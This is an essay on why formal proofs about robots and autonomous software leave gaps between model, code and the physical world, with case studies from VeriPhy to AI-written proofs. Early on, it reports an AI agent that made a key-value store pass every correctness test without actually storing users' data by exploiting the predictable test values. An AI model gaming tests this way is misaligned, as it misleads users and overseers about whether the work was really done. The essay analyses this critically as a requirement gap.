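VIPER's manufacturer could have worked from the same descriptions as Cohn. Edward Lee, a computer scientist who studies computer-controlled machinery, has pointed out that scientists change a model until it fits the thing, while engineers build the thing to fit the model. If a planet leaves its predicted orbit, astronomers conclude that the prediction was wrong, but if a logic gate gives the wrong output, the factory treats the gate as faulty and throws the chip away.

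This partly answers Fetzer. In a letter that Barwise discusses, Bevier and colleagues had argued that the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is small enough to neglect. On Lee's account, it is small because manufacturers work hard to keep it small. The claim that a chip behaves like its model is still a claim about the physical world, and observation could refute it. But the manufacturer can test each chip instead of just hoping that it matches the model.

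A robot's manufacturer can make the brakes, motor and controller match the safe-distance formula, for example by rejecting every robot whose brakes are too weak. But the formula also contains V, the maximum speed of obstacles, and the manufacturer can't control how fast pedestrians move.

Suppose the robot with the quick controller drives at 2 m/s, and V, the assumed maximum speed of obstacles, is 1 m/s. The controller then allows it to accelerate with an obstacle 2.46 metres ahead. If the obstacle is a cyclist coming the other way at 7 m/s, they collide in less than 0.3 seconds, while the robot is still moving. The manufacturer can raise V to 7 m/s, but the robot then needs 9.36 metres of clearance and would hardly move on a busy pavement. Some operators can instead change the surroundings, such as by fencing off a warehouse and limiting the speed of its forklifts. Lee's reply covers much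 of what the robot may meet in such a warehouse, but little beyond the robot itself on a public street.

### Two gaps that nobody can certify closed

The old argument now also applies to software written by AI agents. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent tasked with speeding up a key-value store, a program that keeps its users' data and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did so without storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the number that generated them and recomputed them when asked.

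Krentsel and colleagues find two faults here. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down as requirements. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in, because it seemed too obvious. The *model gap* is their name for the modelling gap between assumed and real conditions. In this case, real users' data do not follow the test's pattern. More realistic test data would narrow the model gap, and adding the missing requirement would narrow the requirement gap, but neither change would fix both faults.

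A robot that never moves can meet a formal safety requirement and still be useless, because the requirement leaves out part of what people want from the robot. This is a requirement gap. There can also be a model gap, a difference between the model and the real machine or its surroundings. For example, a robot can slide on a wet floor even though its stopping distance was proved safe, if the model assumed a dry one.

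A sound proof does close a third gap, in which tests fail to catch a program breaking a written requirement under conditions the model includes. Krentsel and colleagues cite the operating-system kernel seL4 as a real system with such a proof. They argue that the other two gaps can't, in general, be certified as closed for a system in an open and changing world.

People often recognise a requirement only when they see it unmet. Somebody may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one out. Certifying a model means establishing that it omits nothing relevant, and reasoning inside the model can't establish what lies outside it. Adding the moon to the early-warning model still leaves the question of what else reflects radar. The world also changes, sometimes because of the system itself. Pedestrians who learn that robots always brake may start to step out in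 front of them.

The paper allows exceptions, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and nobody disputes the right answer for each, so both gaps can be closed. But this works only for that one property, and only on the assumption that the circuit follows the rules of Boolean logic, which Fetzer said nobody could prove of an adder made of silicon.

Krentsel and colleagues conclude that developers should keep narrowing the gaps between model and machine with evidence from real use. That seems right, but it is hard to know how much progress they have made, because finding one thing the model left out, such as the moon, doesn't show how many others remain.

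### Proofs that nobody reads

Smith, Fetzer, and Krentsel and colleagues rightly rule out certainty about machines in the open world, but they all allow that a proof can count as evidence. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis reject even that in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), where they write that they can't see how program verification could affect anyone's confidence in a program.

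Their argument starts with mathematics, where a proof alone doesn't make people believe a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others simplify, generalise and use it. Mistakes still survive. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results in topology and exchanged their proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. Only a third proof, by another group, shifted opinion towards the Americans.

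De Millo and colleagues imagine a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification that is tedious, shallow and of no use for any other program. They argue that nobody will read such a proof, and that a proof nobody can read and understand is worthless.

A program checks every step of the robot theorem's proof, so people need to read only the checker's small core. If they had to find errors by reading the proof itself, this objection would be serious. De Millo and colleagues considered automatic checking but thought that a verifier for real programs was out of the question, and they predicted that if somebody did build one, it would always output "NOT VERIFIED". The proof of seL4 shows that they were wrong. Cohn's proofs about VIPER's block model already ran to several million steps, and she hoped for a common format so that a second laboratory could recheck such proofs with its own software.

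Looking back on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport credits De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but complains that they made verification look like a choice between sensible engineering and naive zeal. In *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) admits mixed feelings about the paper but thinks some of its points are still relevant.

A computer can check the steps of a proof, but people still have to read the model and the safety property, which may be long. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French railways, which needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. The robot on its track is a much better case because its model fits on a page.

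They also argue that agreement between a program and its specification means something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a proof fails, developers change the program or the specification to fit the other. A roboticist could do the same by weakening the safety property until the proof succeeds. Mitsch and colleagues had a better reason for limiting theirs to "never hits anything while it is moving", since no controller can stop something else from hitting a parked robot, but a reader should ask for such a reason whenever a safety property is weakened.

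Their last warning is that people tend to remove precautions from a system that seems provably right, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. They call this the "Titanic effect". The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none. A manufacturer might similarly leave the bumper off a robot that has been proved never to hit anything while moving. The theorem would still be true, but if the robot slid on a wet floor and hit something, the collision would do more damage.

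## The case for proving only the robot's decisions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that nobody can model the real world exactly, so in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* they propose proving only that a robot never chooses an action it believes will lead to something bad. They rely on other methods, such as sensor tests and mathematical analysis of the steering, to show that the robot's beliefs are true and that its actions have the intended effects.

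*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) replaces the usual safety property, □¬bad, with □B¬bad, where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and B means "the robot believes that". The paper also describes the new property as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but this is a weaker claim than the formula, which requires the robot to always believe that nothing bad is happening. A robot with a dead camera may have no beliefs about obstacles, so it never believes that it is about to hit one. Many of the properties checked later in the paper avoid this problem by tying an action to a belief. For example, a car may accelerate only if it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front, so without that belief it doesn't accelerate.

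### An agent above the controls

The method needs a robot with separate layers, with the hardware at the bottom. Above it, a control system handles continuous motion, as an autopilot does when it flies an aircraft to a given place. At the top, a program called a *rational agent* makes the larger choices, such as where to fly, and intervenes again only if something unexpected happens.

A rational agent makes choices for explicit reasons, metaphorically called beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's database, and it may be wrong. A goal is something the program keeps working towards. A plan lists what to do when a certain event occurs and certain beliefs are present.

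Dennis and colleagues describe a cruise control agent whose goal is to drive at the speed limit. If the agent believes that the distance to the next car is safe and that the driver is pressing neither pedal, it accelerates. If it stops believing that the distance is safe, it brakes. Another program reads the sensors and gives the agent only four yes-or-no facts: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. These facts have only 16 combinations, so a computer can try them all, which it couldn't do with the infinitely many possible distances and speeds.

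### Checking the program itself

In ordinary model checking, somebody first describes the program in the tool's own language, and the description may differ from the program. Dennis and colleagues use *program model checking*, in which the tool explores the program's actual code. Their tool extends Java PathFinder, which NASA developed for checking Java programs. It works like this:

1. The engineers write the property in logic, for instance that the car accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe.
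2. They read the agent's program to find out which facts it can receive from outside.
3. The tool runs the program on a modified virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs), which can save the program's state and return to it later.
4. Whenever the agent asks for new facts, the tool picks one combination and lets the program continue. Later it goes back to the same point and tries the others.
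5. After every step, the tool checks the property. If it is false, the tool stops and prints the steps that led there. If no untried branch remains, the property holds in every run.

Suppose a programmer forgets to include a distance check in the plan for when a driver presses the accelerator. Test drivers might never press it while they are too close to another car, but the tool will try that combination and report the problem. It will also try odd combinations, such as braking and accelerating at once, which drivers may never do but a broken sensor could report.

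The traceability assumption is much easier to justify for this layer, because the engineers can install the same program they checked. They still have to trust the checking tool, the software that executes the agent's language, and the list of incoming facts, which Dennis and colleagues drew up by hand.

The method has found bugs in code written without verification in mind. Fisher and colleagues describe an agent for a satellite that has to stay on a given path. A broken fuel line can push the satellite off the path, and the agent should then bring it back. If an order to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, the satellite could try to go to two places at once. The researchers found this bug when their attempt to prove that the satellite would always return to its path failed.

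Engineers can also draw conclusions about the world by adding assumptions about it. Dennis and colleagues checked a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors also work correctly and the survivor stays put, it follows that the robot will find the survivor. The proof fails without the assumption that the survivor stays put, because the survivor could crawl into a square the robot has already searched. As in Mitsch and colleagues' proofs, the assumptions about the world are stated explicitly in the theorem.

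### An aircraft and the rules of the air

An unmanned aircraft in shared airspace should follow the same rules as a human pilot. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says that the British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words and that formalising all of them is impractical. For *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues used a selection of the rules and added rules of good airmanship from interviews with experts. They checked 23 properties of the Executive, an agent that flew an aircraft in a simulator.

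One rule requires two aircraft that approach each other head-on to turn right. The corresponding property is that if the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has switched to "emergency avoid". The property doesn't include the right turn because a separate route planner works out the turn, and the proof assumes that the planner does this correctly. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so the property would hold even if the switch came too late. An earlier version in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* did include the right turn, but only as the agent's belief about the aircraft's direction.

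The most useful result was a failed check. The Executive requested the fuel level at three points in a flight and should have deleted each reading after use, but it failed to do so at one of them. It could therefore hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route it didn't have enough fuel to fly. The tool found the error in under six minutes. Simulated flights had missed it because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. After the repair, the tool took almost two hours to confirm that the property held. The method can therefore catch false beliefs caused by errors in how the agent manages its own beliefs, but not those caused by a faulty sensor.

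Another rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft. Yes-or-no facts are not enough to check this, so Webster and colleagues added a model of two aircraft flying towards each other and kept only the Executive's plans needed for this encounter. In the model, the aircraft never came closer than 1,129 feet. In the flight simulator, the same manoeuvre brought them within 820 feet, partly because the model let the aircraft change direction instantly. With gradual turns, the model's figure fell to 929 feet. The aircraft kept the rule in all three cases, but if the limit had been 1,000 feet, the first model would have passed and the simulated aircraft would have broken the rule. The modelling gap therefore returns when a property concerns physical distances instead of beliefs.

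### A robot in a house

The Care-O-bot is a commercially available "robot butler" with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. At the University of Hertfordshire it works in a suburban house with more than 50 sensors. Its 31 rules determine what it does. One of them sends it to the living room to announce "The fridge door is open!" when the door has been open for more than 30 seconds.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, rewrote these rules by hand in Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and machines, and a program translated the result for a model checker. They proved four properties:

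- If somebody tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If somebody tells it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If somebody is on the sofa and the television is on, it eventually comes over and asks whether they would like to watch together.
- At 5 pm, it eventually believes that the person's medicine is due.

The last property came from a requirement that the robot remind the person to take the medicine. A robot that believed the medicine was due but gave no reminder would still satisfy the property.

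In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues then wrote a new model by hand for a different model checker and could no longer prove any of the properties from the first study. In the first model, the doorbell never rang and only one rule could apply at a time. In the new one, any sensor could change at any moment, and urgent rules could interrupt less urgent ones. For example, if somebody leaves the fridge open while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, the robot stops to announce that the fridge is open. Both studies used the robot's 31 default rules, so the difference in results came from the models.

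Of the seven properties in the second study, three were true and four were false, all as the researchers expected. They found one small bug, a wrongly set flag, but Dixon writes in *Verifying Autonomous Robots* that they found it by reading the rules. Dixon also describes a later tool that translates such rules automatically. This avoids the errors of copying by hand, but engineers then have to trust the translator.

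The studies therefore differ in how closely they examined what the robot runs:

| Case | What the tool checked | Where the robot ran |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor search | The agent program | Nowhere, as it is an illustration |
| Satellite | The agent program | In simulations and a hardware test facility |
| Cruise control | The agent program | In a simple simulation |
| Unmanned aircraft | The agent program, cut down for the 500-foot rule | In a flight simulator |
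| Care-O-bot, first study | A hand-written model, translated by a program | In a house |
| Care-O-bot, second study | A hand-written model | In a house |

The aircraft work also began with a separate model, described in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* by Webster, Fisher and colleagues. So the claim that there is no model to trace back to holds for programs that flew or drove in simulators and test facilities, but not for the one robot here that worked in a house. A robot in which a single neural network turns camera images into movements has no separate agent to check.

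### Blame on the road

The car industry divides the problem in a similar way. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for driverless cars. They proved that a car that follows the rules never causes a crash, as the rules define "cause". The proof assumes that the car's measurements of other cars' positions and speeds are correct. A separate statistical argument covers sensing errors and relies on redundant sensing systems that are unlikely to fail together.

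The rule for following another car assumes much the same worst case as the safe-distance formula for the robot on its track: the rear car accelerates until it can respond. It also assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², and the rear car responds within a second and accelerates at up to 2 m/s². The rear car covers 31 metres before it brakes and another 85.3 metres while braking. The front car needs 75 metres to stop, so the gap has to be at least 41.3 metres.

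The proof includes braking distances, so it covers more than a proof about beliefs, but it depends on the numbers being right. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the safe gap grows to 60.1 metres. The rules also determine who is responsible for a crash, though a passenger might hope for more than that. If another car cuts in too closely and a crash follows, the driverless car may be blameless even though its passengers are hurt.

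### When the belief is false

The main weakness of proving only decisions is that a correct decision based on a false belief can still cause deaths. If the Executive's sensor misses another aircraft, the Executive never believes there is an intruder, so the property about intruders holds whatever the Executive does, even if the two aircraft collide.

A false belief can also come from a mistake in a formula. The cruise-control agent relies on another program to calculate whether the distance is safe. Dennis and colleagues reproduce the formula from an earlier proof, but their printed version omits the distance that the car covers at its current speed before it can react. With the numbers from the last example, the printed formula would let the car accelerate 1.4 metres behind the car in front, when it needs a gap of more than 41.3 metres. This is probably a copying slip, and their program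 may well have used the correct formula. But the proof about the agent would succeed either way, because it covers only whether the agent accelerates without the belief "safe". Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they assume somebody has calculated "safe" correctly.

Fisher and colleagues reply that it matters whether a robot causes danger by accident or knowingly. They call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger because its beliefs were wrong. They compare this to how we judge people, whom we consider safe if they competently make the safest choice they can with the information they have. Authorities certifying an aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe and don't examine the pilot's intentions further, but engineers can check the intentions of an agent.

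This reply is useful to an accident investigator because, if the aircraft ran the program the engineers checked, the investigator can rule out a decision that violated the proved properties and look instead at the sensors, the route planner or the controls.

A passenger, though, wants to know how likely an accident is. Suppose that without the proof, a fleet would have 100 accidents in a million hours, 10 from bad decisions and 90 from false beliefs or failed actions. Even a perfect proof about decisions would prevent only 10. If the shares were reversed, it would prevent 90, but the proof gives no information about what share of accidents bad decisions cause.

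The comparison with pilots doesn't help much here either, because getting a pilot's licence takes more than knowing the rules and having good intentions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that pilots must pass tests on many things besides the Rules of the Air. It calls checking an agent against those rules "necessary, though not sufficient" for broader confidence. Fisher's 2019 talk, *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, similarly divided trustworthiness into at least two parts: whether the robot works reliably, and whether it is trying to help us. A proof about the robot's decisions is mainly evidence that it is trying to help.

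Even so, the proof has some value for the passenger, because it makes other evidence more useful. Engineers can test how often a sensor misses an aircraft, but the result is a poor guide to safety if the agent might fly towards an aircraft it has seen. Once the proof has ruled this out, better sensors should mean fewer accidents.

Dennis and colleagues hoped to combine the two kinds of evidence in a single theorem. In their example, if the sensors and the robot's actions were each, say, 98% reliable, the theorem would show that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. This result would cover only the agent's beliefs, so somebody would also have to find out how often the aircraft gets into danger without the agent registering it.

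## Whether the code can be traced back to the model

The model of the tank was correct, but the programmer typed a multiplication sign instead of a division sign, so the program was wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues' survey of formal methods for robots identifies this "last link", from formal model to program code, as a weak point. A team may spend months proving a theorem about a model, but if a programmer then writes the code using the model as a guide, the theorem doesn't prevent mistakes in the code.

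The team needs a *refinement*, a relation in which a more detailed description allows only behaviour that the more abstract one allows. The limit in the tank example was 1 litre a second, so a program that picks 0.5 refines the model, but the mistyped program, which picks 4, does not.

A safety property must hold on every run, so a program that refines a safe model is safe too. Refinements can also be chained. If the machine code refines the source code and the source code refines the model, then the machine code refines the model. But this argument works only if every step has been justified. Engineers can justify the step from model to source code in several ways, each of which requires trusting different things.

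### Generating the code from the model

One way to link the code to the model is to generate both from the same design. In RoboChart, a notation developed at the University of York, engineers draw a controller as a diagram of states, such as "moving" and "turning", connected by arrows for the events that lead from one to the next. A companion tool, RoboTool, translates the diagram into both a mathematical model that a model checker can examine and code for the robot. In a case study published in 2024, the York group designed a robot that explores its surroundings and ran the generated code in simulation and on two physical robot platforms.

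This removes typing mistakes, but the model checker examines the first translation and the robot runs the second. If two events arrive at the same moment and the generated code handles them in a different order from the mathematical model, the robot may do something that the model checker never checked. The tool has proved a property of the mathematical model. People still have to trust that the code behaves the same way, although the runs on two platforms give some evidence that it does.

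A *proved translator* comes with a theorem that, for every input, its output refines the input. One proof serves every robot built with the translator. The proof needs exact mathematical definitions of the input and output languages, and writing one for a language as large as C++ is a lot of work, so most code generators are trusted without a proof.

Even a translator that had been proved correct would leave some code unproved. A controller that runs on two different robots has to call functions such as "move at this speed", and somebody writes those functions separately for each robot.

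### Deriving the model from the code

The translation can also start from the software. GenoM, a tool from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, helps engineers build the lower layers of a robot's software, such as the component that reads a laser scanner. The engineer describes the component's tasks, how often each one runs, the short pieces of C or C++ it executes, and a limit on how long each piece takes. GenoM uses this description to generate the program that ties the pieces together, and can use the same description to generate a model in Fiacre, a formal language for systems in which timing matters. A model checker can then establish, for instance, that a task always finishes before it is due to run again, which rules out the kind of lateness that made the tank overflow.

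When a component changes, it gets a new model, so nobody has to keep a second description up to date by hand. But the model contains only what the description contains. For each piece of C code, it includes a maximum running time but not what the code computes. It could therefore show that the tank's controller is never late, if the time limits are right, but not whether the controller computes (10 − 8)/2 or (10 − 8) × 2.

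Newer tools translate the computation as well. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used existing tools to translate production cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into the language of the theorem prover Lean. AI provers then helped to prove that the translated code meets a mathematical specification. A mistyped sign would make the proof fail. The proof is about the Lean version, though, so it applies to the Rust program only if the tools translated it faithfully.

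### Proving the code against its specification

A third approach is to prove properties of the code directly. Researchers in Bremen developed SAMS, a safety component for mobile robots. It uses the robot's speed and steering to compute the area the robot would sweep if it braked now. If the laser scanner detects something in that area, the robot brakes. The researchers wrote the program in ordinary C, attached a formal specification to its functions, and proved in the theorem prover Isabelle that the code meets the specification. They built the component for certification to SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety levels in IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems.

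The link between source code and specification is as strong here as it can be, but we still have to trust Isabelle, the mathematical definition of C that the proof uses, the compiler, and the specification itself. The specification requires the computed area to cover everywhere the robot can go while braking, so it includes a small model of how the robot brakes. If the real brakes are weaker than in the model, the code still meets its specification, but the area it computes is too small.

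This method also takes a lot of work per line of code, which is one reason to apply it to a small component that can stop the robot rather than to all of the robot's software.

### Comparing recorded runs with the model

The method that takes the least effort is *trace validation*. Engineers make the program log its steps while it runs, and a tool checks whether the model could have taken the same steps. If the mistyped tank controller logged "level 8, inflow 4", the check would fail at once, because the model allows an inflow of at most 1.

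Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), by Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne, gives a large example from outside robotics. Raft is a protocol that lets several computers keep identical copies of the same data even when some of them fail. Researchers had proved the protocol correct, but Antithesis, a company that tests software, kept finding bugs in every major implementation it examined. The proof was fine, but many of these programs implement a slightly different protocol from the published one, either to run faster or to add features.

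Padhye and Wayne used the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 to write formal models from the code of two Raft libraries that companies use in production, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. People reviewed the safety properties and decided which features to include. The team then went back and forth between running a model checker, testing the libraries and trying to complete a proof. All three kinds of work turned up mistakes, some in the libraries and some in the models. They stopped when they could prove the model safe and every test run was consistent with it.

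Both conditions are necessary. A model that allows everything fits every run, so only the safety proof can reject it. Comparing the model with runs is needed to reject one that allows nothing, since such a model is trivially safe. If an AI writes a careless model, the model will probably fail one of the two checks, so it matters less that nobody proved the AI's translation correct.

Still, the proof covers every run of the model, but the link between the model and the code is tested only on runs that somebody recorded. So Antithesis claims a proof only of "the specific designs" in the two libraries, with fixes applied and only for the features in the model. If a robot's testers never try a dangerous case, trace validation can't show that the program handles it as the model does.

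### From a proved model to machine code

*VeriPhy*, by Bohrer and colleagues, is the most complete attempt so far to link a robot's proved model to the instructions its processor executes. It generates code from the model, with a proof for nearly every step. However, the generated code is a guard around the robot's controller, and the controller can be any program in any language.

In the model, a robot drives down a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. If d is at least εV, where V is the robot's top speed and ε is the longest time between two decisions, the robot may pick any speed up to V. Otherwise it has to stop. The robot in the experiments had a top speed of 25 centimetres a second and made a decision at least every 0.22 seconds. It could travel up to 5.5 centimetres between decisions, so it had to stop if the obstacle was closer than that.

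From this model the *ModelPlex* method derives a formula for checking decisions. Without some bookkeeping, the formula is

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

where v⁺ is the speed that the controller proposes. The guard then repeats the following cycle:

1. The controller proposes a speed.
2. The guard checks the proposal against the formula and replaces it with zero if it fails.
3. The robot adopts the resulting speed, and its sensors take new readings.
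4. The guard checks whether these readings fit the model's account of motion and timing. If they don't, it reports a violation and hands over to emergency code that nobody has proved.

At 6 centimetres, the guard accepts a proposed speed of 25 centimetres a second. At 5 centimetres, it rejects every proposal except zero, even 10 centimetres a second, which would take the robot only 2.2 centimetres further before its next decision. This happens because the guard is exactly as conservative as the model, which always assumes top speed.

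With the guard in place, the traceability assumption no longer depends on the quality of the controller. The guard stops any decision that violates the model from reaching the motors, whether the decision comes from a typing mistake or a badly trained neural network.

#### Real numbers and 32-bit words

The formula is about real numbers, which can be arbitrarily large and precise. A processor's 32-bit word holds whole numbers only up to about 2.1 billion. If a program adds 1 billion to 2 billion, the result typically wraps round to about −1.3 billion. If εV wrapped round to a negative value in this way, the test d ≥ εV would succeed at any distance, and the guard would not stop the robot from driving into the obstacle.

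Bohrer and colleagues prevent this with interval arithmetic. The guard treats each quantity as a range with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds both bounds outwards so that the true value always lies between them. A bound that is too large for 32 bits becomes infinity. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For example, a number between 3 and 5 is less than 6, but it may or may not be less than 4. The guard accepts a proposal only if the formula is true, so the robot stops when the result is unknown. The team proved in Isabelle that whenever the interval version of a formula is true, the real-number version is also true.

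This didn't make the robot stop all the time. The guard measures time in milliseconds and speed in millimetres per second, so its distances are in micrometres. The greatest distance in the experiments was 75 centimetres, or 750,000 micrometres, which needs 20 of the 32 bits.

#### The compiler and what lies beyond it

The guard is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves as the source program specifies. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the CakeML program implements the guarded model, and the compiler's proof extends this result to machine code for ARM and x64 processors. They also rechecked the original safety proof with a proof checker that has itself been proved correct, which took 6.5 seconds for the robot.

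The final theorem has a few exceptions. The program may run out of memory and stop, and nobody proved that each cycle finishes on time. The program clears unused memory after every cycle to keep the timing predictable, and if a cycle is still late, the check in step 4 fails.

The proofs end at six small functions that connect the guard to everything else, for example by reading the sensors or setting the motors. The user has to write these functions, and no proof covers them. About 150 lines of formal specification describe what they should do, including that the sensor function returns the true values. The paper prints the sensor function as two lines of C, one for the distance and one for the time, and the second line misspells a variable's name. A compiler would reject that mistake, but it would accept a version that stored the time where the distance belongs, and every theorem in the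 chain would still hold.

#### The robot in the corridor

The experiments used a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. It started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it under one of two controllers. One stopped when it should, while the other was deliberately faulty and sped up near the obstacle, so the guard had to override it. The robot braked about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle came closer, the robot stopped before reaching it.

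Bohrer and colleagues also simulated obstacles that moved maliciously. The guard detected that the readings no longer fitted the model and stopped the robot. They count this as safe, although a caption mentions collisions that the environment caused. "Safe" here apparently means much the same as passive safety.

The sensor is the weakest part of the link. The theorem assumes it is exact, but its readings could be 3 centimetres off, and it detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. The team left a margin of about 3 centimetres for wrong readings. A missed obstacle is worse, because it looks like a long stretch of free corridor and so passes both of the guard's checks. At top speed, the robot then drives another 5.5 centimetres, more than the margin, before the next reading.

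### A car in a simulator

A robot that changes speed instantly and never turns is very different from a car, and its makers later called it "overly simplistic". In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied *VeriPhy* to a car that accelerates, brakes and steers through a series of waypoints. Real cars don't follow a curve exactly, so the model widens each line or arc into a band and only requires the car to stay inside it.

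The proofs show that whenever the car is close enough to a waypoint, it is within the speed limits set for that point. They also show that the car can reach the waypoint, which rules out a car that is safe because it never moves. The theorems don't cover obstacles. The car avoids them only if a separate, unverified planner picks safe waypoints and speed limits.

The two proofs took 868 manual interactions, mostly small simplifications, and about 280,000 automatic steps. That is a lot of work for one car, but the theorems hold for any tolerance, reaction time and braking power. Engineers with a similar car can enter their own values and have *VeriPhy* generate a new guard without another manual proof.

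The team then tested the guard in AirSim, a driving simulator with more realistic physics than the model, using a tolerance of 1 metre. They compared several controllers, with amateur human drivers as a baseline. One controller switched between hard left and hard right, while the others steered more sharply the further the car was from its path.

On the software side the results were good. With the automatic controllers, between 0.1% and 4.7% of decisions failed the guard's check, and the guard replaced them with braking. The car's motion fitted the model less well. The table gives the rate at which the check on motion failed:

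| Course | Hard left or right | Slowest proportionate controller | Fastest proportionate controller | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, medium speed | 36.8% | 8.2% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 18.6% | 4.0% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | Did not finish | 66% | 66% | 48% |

No run violated the safety property. Bohrer and colleagues write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true on the first two courses. On the wide curves, where the automatic controllers averaged almost 30 metres a second, the guarantees did not hold for about two thirds of the time. The proof can't explain why nothing went wrong during that time. The simulated car may have been easy to control, or braking after each failed check may have been enough.

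The guard can prevent only one of the two kinds of failure, which matters for the traceability assumption. It can replace a forbidden proposal from the controller before it has any effect, but if the car slides out of its band, the guard can only report this and brake. The guarantee also assumes perfect sensing, as it did in the corridor. Engineers could widen the tolerance to allow for sensor errors of a known size, but the proofs don't explicitly cover such errors. The results also come from a simulator, though the team planned to try the guard on physical hardware next.

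### Whether proved compilers have fewer bugs

Compilers sometimes translate correct programs into wrong machine code, which is a reason to use a proved compiler, even though programmers who suspect the compiler usually find the mistake in their own code. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the programs' outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without any warning.

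One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof for most of its work. At the time, its front end, the part that reads the C program, was unproved, and Csmith found several bugs there. In one, CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, which turned it into about 4.3 billion, so −1 came out larger than a number that is either 0 or 1. A mistake like this in a robot's code could reverse a test such as "is the speed below the limit?".

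Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, then extended the proof to cover this kind of conversion. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time searching for cases where the new version produced wrong code and found none. It also had none of the bugs they had found in the optimising middle stages of all the other compilers.

Csmith exposed another problem in CompCert, this time in the proved part. For programs that needed a lot of temporary memory, the compiler produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor omitted that limit, so the proof succeeded despite the error. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, detected it. The processor model was incomplete, like the radar station's model in Smith's example, which left out the moon.

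These results are some of the most direct evidence that proofs make software better, because they come from applying the same test to proved and unproved code, often within the same program. They are also reassuring for a project like *VeriPhy*, although its six connecting functions are written in C and compiled with an ordinary compiler.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main argument against proving code was the effort required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test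 Entry Points* (2026).

The properties come from *fuzz tests*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. The libraries already had small fuzz-test programs, and Anthropic turned the expected outcome of 239 of them into theorems. Each theorem states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without crashing, failing an internal check, or trying to misuse memory. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the theorem prover Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them.

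OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would read a 20,000-line verification, and certainly nobody will read these. But a proof can evidently be useful even if nobody reads it, since the work also turned up hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which reads XML files.

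The theorems are also limited to the chosen entry points. They hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread of execution. Some of them are about code that Claude had repaired first, and Claude could not prove every target it tried.

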